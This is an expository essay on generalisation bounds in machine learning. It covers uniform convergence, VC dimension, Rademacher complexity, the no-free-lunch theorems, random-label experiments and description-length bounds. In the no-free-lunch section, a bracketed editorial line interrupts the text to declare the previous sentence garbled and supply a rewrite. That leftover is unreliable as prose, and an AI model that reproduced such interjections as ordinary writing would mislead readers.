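# Generalisation bounds and which function a trained model converges to

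## Training data, error, and the many functions that fit

In supervised learning, a program takes examples, each an input paired with its correct label, and returns a rule for labelling other inputs. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits, with a stated probability, how far the rule's average error on new examples can exceed its average error on the training examples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the central result in 1971, long before the large neural networks that people now try to apply it to. Many rules fit the same training examples equally well, but training returns only one, and a limit on its average error usually does not determine which.

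### Networks, weights and training

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the subject with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, each belonging to one of ten classes such as cats, ships or trucks. A rule for labelling the photographs is a function that takes pixel values as input and returns a class.

A neural network is a formula for such a function, with many adjustable numbers called weights. The formula consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and an offset (which also counts as a weight), and applies a fixed, simple operation to the total. A common choice, called ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The numbers in the last layer give the label. The architecture is the layout of layers and units. Each setting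 of the weights determines one function, though many settings can determine the same one. An architecture's function class is the set of all functions it can compute under any setting of its weights. More generally, the function class of a learning method is the set of functions it can return.

Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct labels. Practitioners use a smooth loss that depends on how far each output lies on the right or wrong side of the dividing line. They don't simply count mistakes, because a tiny change in one weight usually changes no label, so the count wouldn't show which way to adjust the weight. Gradient descent computes, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic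 gradient descent (SGD) does this with a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes much less computation than using the whole collection. The procedure uses no input outside the training data, and after enough steps a large network often labels every training example correctly.

### True risk, empirical risk and the gap

The theory assumes that the training examples and the new examples to which a bound applies are all drawn independently from the same fixed, unknown probability distribution, called the training distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, and it often fails in real deployments.

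For a function f, a training distribution D and a sample S of n labelled examples, the basic quantities are:

- true risk: R(f) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y, for an example (x, y) from D
- empirical risk: R_S(f) = the number of examples in S that f gets wrong, divided by n
- generalisation gap: R(f) − R_S(f)

Anyone holding the sample can compute the empirical risk. Nobody can compute the true risk without knowing D, so practitioners estimate it by keeping some examples out of training and counting mistakes on those. (Vocabulary varies a good deal here. Many papers write "generalisation error" for the error rate on held-out examples, not for the gap.)

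The generalisation gap is the difference between a function's error on the training sample and its error on new examples, so an inaccurate function can still have a small gap. For example, a rule that labels every CIFAR-10 photograph "cat" has a gap close to zero because it is wrong on about 90% of the training images and about 90% of new ones.

An interpolating function fits every training example exactly. Its empirical risk is zero, so its generalisation gap equals its true risk. There are usually many interpolating functions, and they disagree about inputs outside the sample. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method return one of them rather than another. It can come from the choice of function class or from the procedure that picks a function within that class. Textbook theory mostly deals with the choice of class. For a large neural network, most of the inductive bias has to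 come from the procedure, because the class contains nearly every function.

### Functions of seven bits

We can count the possible functions in a much smaller problem than CIFAR-10, where each input is seven binary digits, from 0000000 to 1111111, and a function assigns true or false to each input. One such function assigns true when at least four of the digits are 1. There are 2^7 = 128 inputs, and each function is a list of 128 true-or-false answers, so there are 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38.

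*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) introduced a network for this system with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, or 2,001 weights if every unit has an offset. The researchers checked that this network can express almost all of the 2^128 functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied the system further and compared its role to that of the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet that physicists use to test ideas.

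Suppose a learner sees the correct labels for 64 of the inputs but not for the other 64. A function that fits the revealed labels can assign either label to each hidden input, so 2^64 functions (about 1.8 × 10^19) fit perfectly. Exactly one of these is right on every hidden input, 64 make one mistake, and 2,016 make two. About a tenth make exactly 32 mistakes, the number expected from random guessing, and more than 99% make between 20 and 44.

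Getting at least 90% of the hidden inputs right means making at most 6 mistakes. Exactly 83,278,001 of the fitting functions meet this standard, or about 4.5 in every trillion. A program that drew fitting functions at random, each equally likely, would need about 220 billion draws on average to find one.

Network training strongly favours some of the functions that fit the training data over others. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 labelled inputs until they made no mistakes on those inputs, then tested the networks on the remaining 64. A learner that picked uniformly among the fitting functions scored no better than chance. The networks did better when the correct function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. Repeating the training from 1,000 random starting points gave many different functions for the same labels, so training does not always produce the same function.

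### No free lunch

The networks' success on some targets must be offset by worse performance on others. This follows from the results now known as the no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, and the seven-bit problem is enough to show the proof. With the 64 revealed labels fixed, there are 2^64 ways to label the 64 hidden inputs. Any one hidden input is labelled true in exactly half of these completions and false in the other half, so whatever a learning method predicts for that input is right in half of them. The same holds for every hidden input, so every learning method makes an average of 32 mistakes out of 64 across all completions.

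Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a small example. Bowls of oatmeal have three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds of bowl, and a learner knows whether six of them are tasty. The other two can be labelled in four ways. Any method gets both right in one of these four cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in one. All methods therefore have the same average accuracy and the same spread of good and bad outcomes, but they do well in different cases. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the average error rate for k possible labels as (k − 1)/k, which is 90% for ten classes. The tutorial *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates the same fact with performance curves over all possible distributions, which have equal areas underneath.

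These averages cover only error on unseen inputs. True risk also includes inputs in the sample, where an interpolating function makes no mistakes if the labels are noise-free. If the training distribution gives all 128 inputs equal weight, a function that is wrong on half of the unseen inputs has a true risk of 25%, and one that is wrong on all of them has a true risk of 50%. The difference between the two measures nearly vanishes in large problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a result that its expected value is at most n/2^m for n training examples when the inputs are m binary digits and all equally likely. This bound is one half for seven digits and 64 examples, but less than one in a million for 40 digits and a million examples.

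Researchers disagree about how much the no free lunch theorem matters because it averages over every possible completion of the labels with equal weight. This weighting assumes that the revealed labels carry no information about the hidden ones. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. Under the uniform assumption, it is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Nothing can be learned in such a world, so it is unsurprising that all methods perform equally well on average. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) argues that the theorem's practical relevance depends on how real problems are distributed and how well a learner's bias matches them.

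Wolpert replies that rejecting a uniform weighting of target functions does not by itself justify preferring one learning method to another. As many non-uniform weightings favour method A over method B as the reverse, so a user who prefers A must justify the weighting that suits it. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two scientists who test the same methods on held-back data. One keeps the method that does best, which is ordinary cross-validation, while the other keeps the method that does worst. Over all possible target functions, the two scientists do equally well when each win is weighted by its size, although Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct a target on which choosing the worst method wins.

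Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify the uniform weighting, since his claim that all methods are equivalent depends on it, and that he never does. This seems right to me. Even readers hostile to the theorem can still accept a weaker statement that needs no weighting.

[The last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Their reply seems right, and both sides can in any case accept a weaker statement, which needs no weighting at all."]

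Any method that maps data to a function does badly on some problem where another method does well. The textbook version of this result, due to Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, applies when the sample is no larger than half the set of inputs. For every method, there is then some distribution on which its expected true risk is at least a quarter, while another method's is zero. The labels alone therefore never determine the right function on unseen inputs, so a method also needs an inductive bias that suits the problem. The best-known candidate is a preference for simple functions.

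Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconcile the bounds with the no-free-lunch theorem by noting that the gap between training error and error on unseen inputs can be small even when both errors are large. Suppose inputs have 40 digits, a fair coin has fixed the label of each, and somebody picks 1,000 functions before looking at a million labelled examples. Each function will be wrong on about half of the examples and about half of all other inputs. The gap is then close to zero, in line with the bounds, and the error on unseen inputs is about one half, in line with the theorem. Wolpert also objects that the usual proofs hold the unknown target fixed and average over possible samples, whereas a user has one known sample and an unknown target. This objection is part of an old dispute between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statistics, and it does not make the bounds false.

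### Three questions about a trained model

Discussions of generalisation often conflate three questions. How large is the gap between a function's error on its training sample and its error on new examples from the same distribution? Which function does training return? And how does that function behave on inputs from a different distribution?

A generalisation bound concerns the size of the gap. In the seven-bit problem, with all 128 inputs equally likely, suppose a bound gives a very good guarantee, that an interpolating function has a true risk of at most 5%. This permits up to 6 mistakes, all on the 64 hidden inputs, which leaves exactly the 83,278,001 functions counted earlier. Two of these functions can disagree on as many as 12 inputs. The 5% guarantee does not identify which of them the network computes or which inputs it gets wrong.

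The separation is clearer if the training distribution produces only the 64 inputs that begin with 0 and the sample covers all of them. All 2^64 fitting functions then have a true risk of zero and a generalisation gap of zero, but they disagree in every possible way about inputs that begin with 1. Lattimore and Hutter give a four-digit example in which the correct answer is the first digit. If the training data are the eight inputs that begin with 0, the simplest function that fits them is probably "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight.

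Anyone who knows both the function that training returned and the correct function can calculate the error under any distribution. However, an error rate alone is not enough to identify the returned function.

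## Bounds from the size of the function class

The simplest generalisation bounds depend on how many functions a learning method could return. The more there are, the more likely it is that one of them fits the training sample by luck. The proof has two steps, one for a single function and one for the whole class.

### Counting functions

Suppose somebody fixes a function f before drawing the sample. Each training example then works like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R(f), and R_S(f) is the share of wrong tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far that share can stray from the true probability:

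P(|R(f) − R_S(f)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the gap is at most about 0.6 percentage points with 95% probability. By the same inequality, held-out examples give a reliable estimate of true risk if nobody used them to choose the function. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, the gap is at most about 1.4 points with the same probability.

The inequality does not cover a trained network's error on its own training sample, because training uses that sample to pick the function. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, one of them will probably get ten heads, and anyone who then picks out that person's coin will overestimate its bias. The remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If a class H contains |H| functions, the probability that any of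 them has a gap above ε is at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

|R(f) − R_S(f)| ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

The bound holds for all the functions at once, so it holds for whichever one training returns. Theorists call this kind of guarantee uniform convergence. For 1,000 functions picked in advance, a million examples and δ = 5%, the bound limits the gap to about 0.23 percentage points.

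The bound depends only on the logarithm of the class's size, but for a neural network even the logarithm is too large. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 examples, the bound is √(22.2 million / 100,000), or about 15. The gap can never exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing it to 10 percentage points would take about 1.1 billion examples.

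### VC dimension

Counting weight settings overstates the size of a class, since many settings give the same function, and the count is infinite when weights can be any real number. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the ways a class can label a finite set of inputs. A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions can produce every possible true-or-false labelling of that set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

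Sterkenburg and colleagues use the example of judging whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and one simple class consists of all straight lines with "good" on one side and "bad" on the other. Three mangoes that are not on one straight line can get all eight labellings, because a line can separate any one of them from the other two. Four mangoes cannot get all sixteen. If one lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three. If they form a four-sided figure, no line puts two opposite corners on one side and the other two on the other. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 3.

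For problems with two labels, the fundamental theorem of statistical learning states that a class has uniform convergence, at a rate that holds for every training distribution, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. In the quantitative version, the gap for a class of VC dimension d is at most a constant times √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n), so d takes the place of ln|H|. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) lists problems, including some with more than two labels, in which learning is possible although uniform convergence fails. Even with two labels, an infinite VC dimension rules out only a guarantee for all distributions, and a method may still do well on the distribution its data come from.

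VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters. For example, one class of functions labels a number x by the sign of sin(αx), with α as the only parameter. For the inputs 0.1 and 0.01, setting α to π makes both signs positive, 11π makes only the first negative, 101π makes only the second negative, and 111π makes both negative. The same method works when we add 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, because adding 10^i × π to α turns the sign at 10^(−i) negative and leaves the others as they were. The class therefore shatters sets of any size, so its VC dimension is infinite. This depends on α having unlimited digits. If α has 32 bits, the class has at most 2^32 functions, and the finite-class bound for 50,000 examples is about 1.6 percentage points.

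The theorem also doesn't require the individual functions to be simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the guarantee would be just as strong for a small class made up entirely of complicated functions.

### Rademacher complexity

VC dimension takes no account of which inputs are in the sample. Rademacher complexity does. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, assign labels σ_1, …, σ_n to the sample's inputs by fair coin tosses, and find the function in the class that agrees with them best. The Rademacher complexity is the average, over all the coin tosses, of the largest value of

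(1/n) × (σ_1 f(x_1) + … + σ_n f(x_n))

The Rademacher complexity is 0 for a class with one function, since there is no other function to choose when the tosses change, and 1 for a class that can match every labelling. Take a class with two functions, "every mango is good" and "every mango is bad". With two mangoes, one of the functions matches both tosses half the time, and otherwise each function gets one right and one wrong, so the complexity is 1/2. With 100 mangoes it is about 0.08. With high probability, the true risk of every function in the class is at most its empirical risk plus the Rademacher complexity and a term that shrinks like 1/√n.

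### Norms, margins and stability

A function class too large for a useful bound can still contain smaller classes that have one. A designer can order these classes by capacity and penalise the larger ones, so that training selects a function from a smaller class unless a larger class fits the data sufficiently better. This is the classical justification for regularisation, a term for such penalties and other methods that discourage overfitting.

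Norm bounds use the size of the weights to measure the size of the function class. The margin of an example is the amount by which the network's output for the correct class exceeds its highest output for any other class. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing any predicted label, so a margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights. If a linear function with weight vector w of length ‖w‖ fits all n training examples with a margin of at least γ, and the inputs have bounded length, the bound on the generalisation gap is proportional to ‖w‖ / (γ√n). Neither the number of weights nor the number of input features appears in the bound. For deep networks, ‖w‖ is replaced by the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch an input, usually along with a measure of how far training moved the weights from their starting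 values.

Stability bounds depend on the learning method rather than its function class. A method is uniformly stable to degree β if replacing one training example never changes the loss on any example by more than β. Suppose we replace a training example with a fresh one and run the method again. The resulting function was not trained on the removed example, but its loss on that example is within β of the original function's loss. Averaged over samples, the gap between training and test loss is therefore at most β. Stability bounds help with methods such as nearest-neighbour classification, which labels each input by a vote among the closest training examples and whose class has infinite VC dimension.

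### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested these explanations by training standard image networks on CIFAR-10 training photographs, each given a label drawn at random from the ten classes, so that there was no relationship between image and label to learn. They left the architecture, the optimiser and its settings unchanged. The table shows their results, in per cent, without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images.

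| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted photographs with scrambled pixels and images of pure noise. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels towards 90%, the error rate of guessing. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20%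 of random labels.

The researchers also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their construction places the inputs in order along a line and gives each one a ReLU unit that becomes active just before it. The first input activates only the first unit, the second activates only the first two, and so on. The output weights can therefore be set one at a time, each fitting one more label without changing the outputs for earlier inputs. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, 102,352 weights are enough.

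These results rule out any explanation that relies on a bound with the same value for true and random labels. The gap on random labels was about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound that depends only on the architecture, images, optimiser and sample size must be at least that large. Those were all the same with true labels, so the bound is just as large for them. This applies to bounds from the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity of the network's full class. Rademacher complexity is defined as an average over random labellings, so the experiment comes close to measuring it, and its value is close to 1.

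Uniform stability also fails to give a useful bound. If a method fits every labelling, changing the label of one training example changes the returned function's prediction on that input, so β for the error rate is 1. Weaker notions of stability that take the data into account avoid this problem, but Zhang and colleagues noted that they had been hard to use. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) still describes existing stability bounds as often vacuous or insensitive for interpolating models.

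Restricting the class to the functions that stochastic gradient descent can reach does not make its capacity low. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, call the size of this restricted class the effective capacity. The networks made almost no mistakes in training on random labels, whereas a low effective capacity would have kept the gap small on those labels too, and the networks would have made many.

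Explicit regularisation does not explain the results either. The small Inception network reached 89.05% accuracy on the true test labels with random cropping and weight decay, and 85.75% without them. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 77.84% to 59.80%, when every regulariser was turned off, but this was still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Even with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the ImageNet network fitted 91.18% of random labels. The small AlexNet, however, failed to converge on random labels with weight decay.

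Fitting random labels can involve more than memorisation. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments in which training first on random labels sometimes helped networks learn from fresh images and sometimes hindered them.

The experiment does not rule out explanations that use bounds based on the trained weights, such as norm and margin bounds, or bounds for the class of functions that training returns when the labels are real, because both kinds of bound can take different values for true and random labels. Zhang and colleagues did have some evidence that the size of the weights is a poor guide to generalisation. They fitted a linear model in a very large feature space to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Preprocessing the images cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, but the norm of the weights rose from about 220 to 390. The comparison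 is loose because preprocessing also changes the scale of the inputs.

### Noisy labels

Label noise puts a lower bound on the gap of any interpolating function. Suppose a share q of labels are wrong in a way the input doesn't reveal, so that even the best possible function has a true risk of q. The gap of an interpolating function equals its true risk, so it is at least q, however large the sample is.

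With 10% label noise, no valid bound on the gap of an interpolating function can be below 10%, even with a billion examples. A bound of 12% would still be informative, so Sterkenburg and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that such bounds would be vacuous. The argument does exclude every bound that shrinks to zero as the sample grows, including those the fundamental theorem gives for a class of fixed, finite VC dimension. Yet some interpolating methods predict nearly as well as the noise allows, which is called benign overfitting. A bound that explains this would have to approach the noise rate, and the classical bounds are not designed to do that. When labels are almost free of noise, the argument barely limits how small a bound can be.

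### Functions that fail on a mirrored sample

After the random-label experiments, many researchers looked for bounds that depend on the trained weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how two of these bounds change with the number of training examples, n. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, using one example per step, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and raise the bounds by a factor of nearly 5.

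The bounds have √n in the denominator, but the numerator grew faster. The distance between the starting and final weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' stretching factors grew in proportion to n. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so this growth does not always occur. Nagarajan also tested a simpler explanation, that a network's outputs spike around the training points while its decision boundary stays simple. His thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), reports no strong evidence for it.

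Nagarajan and Kolter then built a problem in which uniform convergence provably fails. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine the label y (+1 or −1), and a very large number D of noise coordinates, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 32/D. The learner is a linear function, trained from zero weights with one gradient step for each of n examples. After training, the signal weights point in the right direction, and the noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

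On any input, the signal contributes 4y to the output. On a new input, the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, this is about 1, so the sign of the output is almost always right. On a training input, the noise weights contain that input's own noise vector, which adds about 32y. This brings the output to about 36y, so the function fits the whole sample.

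If we reverse the sign of every noise coordinate in the training sample and leave the signal and labels unchanged, the noise contributes about −32y and the total is about −28y, so the function gets every example wrong. But the new sample is exactly as probable as the original, because the normal distribution is symmetric around zero.

Uniform convergence therefore fails even for the smallest class that could give a bound, the functions that the learner actually returns, and even if all of them have a true risk below some tiny ε. It allows us to discard a set of samples with total probability δ, but then requires a small gap between true and empirical risk for every remaining function on every remaining sample. If δ is at most 1/4, discarding these samples and their mirror images removes at most half of the probability, so some sample remains together with its mirror image. The function trained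 on that sample has a true risk below ε but an empirical risk of 1 on the mirror image, so the uniform bound must be at least 1 − ε. Removing more functions from the class doesn't help, because the large gap comes from evaluating a good function on a sample other than the one it was trained on.

A similar failure appeared in a trained neural network. Nagarajan and Kolter drew points in 1,000 dimensions from two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, and trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which sphere a point came from. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, although the moved set was as likely to be drawn as the original. Its decision boundary bent around each training point, so it made mistakes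 at predictable places even though its average error was low. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny distortions whose positions depend on the sample.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. On the mirrored sample, the function looks much worse than it is, whereas a user worries about functions that look better than they are. A one-sided bound limits only R(f) − R_S(f). If every function in the class has a true risk below ε, this difference is below ε on any sample, so the argument cannot work against one-sided bounds. But this reasoning assumes the low true risk that a bound is supposed to establish. Nagarajan and Kolter add that existing techniques are essentially two-sided and hard to convert. According to *Understanding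 Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, one-sided uniform convergence also fails in a linear regression example by Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro.

### Replies and later results

In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero would leave a function with very few parameters, good accuracy and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter object that this is a different function, so the bound does not fully explain why the original one works. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, build their reply on such substitutes, which they call surrogates. For a trained function f and a surrogate g, the gap of f is the sum of three terms:

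- R(f) − R(g), the difference between their true risks
- R(g) − R_S(g), the surrogate's own gap
- R_S(g) − R_S(f), the extra training error of the surrogate

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term, and other arguments can deal with the rest.

They illustrate this with strings of binary digits labelled by whether most digits are ones, so flipping every digit reverses the label. Their artificial learner is correct on every input except the exact opposites of its training inputs. With 41 digits and 10,000 examples, its true risk is below one in 200 million. On the sample made of all the opposites, it is almost certain to get everything wrong, so two-sided uniform convergence fails as before. The surrogate discards the first k digits of each training input and averages over random replacements, which makes it unlikely to err on any particular opposite. Working out their bound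 for this case gives a gap of at most about 7% when k is 20 and about 0.005% when k is 30.

Negrea and colleagues treat linear regression with noisy labels in the same way. Their surrogate is the function the method would have returned if the labels had no noise. Any two-sided uniform bound for the original function stays above one and a half times the noise level, but using the surrogate gives a bound that approaches the noise level. After Alexander Tsigler found an error in the first version, Negrea and colleagues restated this result under the stricter conditions that Bartlett and colleagues had used for the same problem.

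The reply shows that uniform convergence can form part of an explanation. It does not give a method for real networks, because someone still has to find a surrogate and control the other two terms. Negrea and colleagues warn that a careless choice of surrogate makes the argument circular. If the surrogate ignores the data, it has no gap of its own, and the decomposition just restates the gap of f. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) similarly objects that such attempts to rescue uniform convergence need either a surrogate or a restricted problem.

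Another repair is to consider only functions that interpolate the sample, meaning that they fit it exactly. This blocks the mirrored-sample argument, because a function that gets the whole mirrored sample wrong does not interpolate it and is excluded. In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved such a bound for linear regression with normally distributed data. The bound is tight enough to show that the interpolating function with the smallest weights can approach the best possible error despite noisy labels. In *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, Yang, Bai and Mei (2021) compared this approach with the classical one in networks whose first layer is random and fixed. They found a setting in which the classical bound for all functions with small weights grows to infinity, while the bound for the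 interpolating functions among them stays informative. Neither result covers a deep network in which all layers are trained.

*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) shows limits on what margin bounds can achieve. One case it studies is a high-dimensional linear problem in which the function with the largest possible margin generalises well. Even for this function, any bound that is a constant divided by a fixed power of the margin is weak with probability close to one half.

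*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves a more general impossibility result. In the overparameterised setting, where the function class is very rich relative to the sample, no bound computed only from the training sample and the returned function can be tight (close to the true risk) for every learning algorithm and every training distribution. The no-free-lunch argument makes this plausible, because the same sample and function can arise under one distribution where the function is accurate and another where it is not, and the bound has the same value in both cases. If an algorithm is accurate on certain distributions, even a bound that uses knowledge of that algorithm cannot be tight for it on every distribution. A bound can still be tight for a particular algorithm on the distributions that occur in practice, but this requires an assumption about those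 distributions.

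## Description length: bounds for a single function

The finite-class bound puts the same limit on the gap for every function in the class, and for a neural network that limit is too large to be useful. A small change to the proof gives each function its own limit, which depends on a weight assigned to the function before seeing the data. The new bound can be useful even for a huge class, as long as the function that training returns has a large enough weight.

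### Unequal shares in the union bound

The finite-class proof divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the functions in the class, but the union bound also works with unequal shares. Suppose we give each function f a weight P(f) before seeing the data, with the weights summing to at most one. These weights are a prior over functions, and the share of f is P(f)δ.

For a single function chosen in advance, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that R(f) exceeds R_S(f) by t or more to e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to P(f)δ and solving for t gives a different t for each function. The probability that any function exceeds its own t is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

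R(f) ≤ R_S(f) + √((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, proves this for any countable class, meaning one that is finite or whose members can be put in an infinite list. Equal weights of 1/|H| give the one-sided finite-class bound. Like the finite-class bound, the countable-class bound covers whichever function training returns.

The weights must not depend on the sample. Someone who chose them after training could assign a weight of 1 to the returned function, and the formula would then give a bound near zero on the gap, even for a network that had memorised random labels.

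One way to assign weights is to count the bits needed to write each function down. Suppose a fixed code gives each function its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. Repeated tosses of a fair coin begin with a particular string of L bits with probability 2^(−L). They can begin with at most one string in the code, so these probabilities sum to at most one. If L(f) is the description length of f, the weights P(f) = 2^(−L(f)) therefore form a valid prior, and ln(1/P(f)) becomes L(f) × ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. An ordinary computer file does not mark its own end, so one file can be the beginning of another. Stating the length first prevents this and adds about 2 log₂ L bits, which is 26 bits for an 8,000-bit file.

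Conversely, any prior P gives a code in which the description length of f is log₂(1/P(f)), rounded up, so choosing a code is equivalent to choosing a prior.

### Sixty thousand labels

The table applies the bound to 60,000 training examples in ten classes, the size of the MNIST training set, with δ = 5%.

| Description length (bits) | Limit on the gap | Limit on true risk, if the function fits every example |
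|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 8,000 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 16,000 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 199,316 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| 32,000,000 | 13.6 | 1.00 |

A function that takes 8,000 bits to describe, about as much as 1,000 characters of program text, has a gap of at most about 0.22. A table of memorised labels needs log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per label, or about 199,000 bits in all, even before it identifies the images. Its bound is 1.07, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1. More data would not help, because the table grows with the sample and the bound stays at √(ln 10 / 2). The network in the last row has a million 32-bit weights, so storing it as a plain file takes 32 million bits, and its bound is vacuous too. A useful bound for a real network requires a much shorter description, which researchers have sometimes found by compressing the network.

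The right-hand column uses a tighter bound for interpolating functions. If f has true risk above ε, the probability that it labels all n examples correctly is at most (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to P(f)δ gives R(f) ≤ 1 − (P(f)δ)^(1/n). For the memorised labels the bound is 90%, the error rate of guessing. The argument goes back to *Occam's Razor*, a 1987 paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, and people often call results of this kind Occam bounds.

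Wilson argues that the description-length bound can differ between real and random labels, unlike the bounds that the random-label experiments ruled out. A short calculation confirms this. A function chosen in advance matches 60,000 random labels with probability 10^(−60,000), and at most 2^L functions have descriptions of L bits or fewer. The probability that any function of 199,295 bits or fewer fits the random labels is therefore below one in a million. A network that fits random labels must have a long description in every code chosen in advance, while a network that fits real labels may have a short one.

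The same formula shows how little it costs to choose among many models using held-out data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, imagine a practitioner who tries 100 million models on 20,000 validation examples. With equal weights of 10^(−8), the gap for the chosen model is at most 2.4 percentage points with 99% probability. (They print 3.4, but their formula gives 2.4.)

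### Kolmogorov complexity

The bound does not specify which code to use, and Kolmogorov complexity is the best-known attempt to make that choice matter less. For a fixed programming language, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. For a function, it is the length of the shortest program that computes the function.

A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, but a string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because there are too few short programs to produce more than a tiny share of strings of that length. Goldblum and colleagues give an upper bound of 2^(1−k) on the share of n-bit strings with a complexity of n − k or less, so fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

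No program can compute K for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program, of perhaps 11,000 bits, could then go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one with K above a million. But no program shorter than a million bits can output that string, which is a contradiction.

Upper limits on K are easy to find, because any program that outputs x has at least the length of the shortest one. That is enough for a generalisation bound, since an unnecessarily long description makes the limit looser but never false. Wilson uses the size of the stored model file, and treats the architecture and the script that loads the model as given, since neither depends on the data. (Wilson prints the resulting prior as at most 2^(−K), but the bound requires it to be at least that.)

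Complexity depends on the programming language, though only up to an additive constant. Let U and V be two general-purpose languages, each able to express every program. The invariance theorem states that for some constant c and every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The constant is the length of an interpreter for V written in U. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x. The constant depends on the two languages but not on the string.

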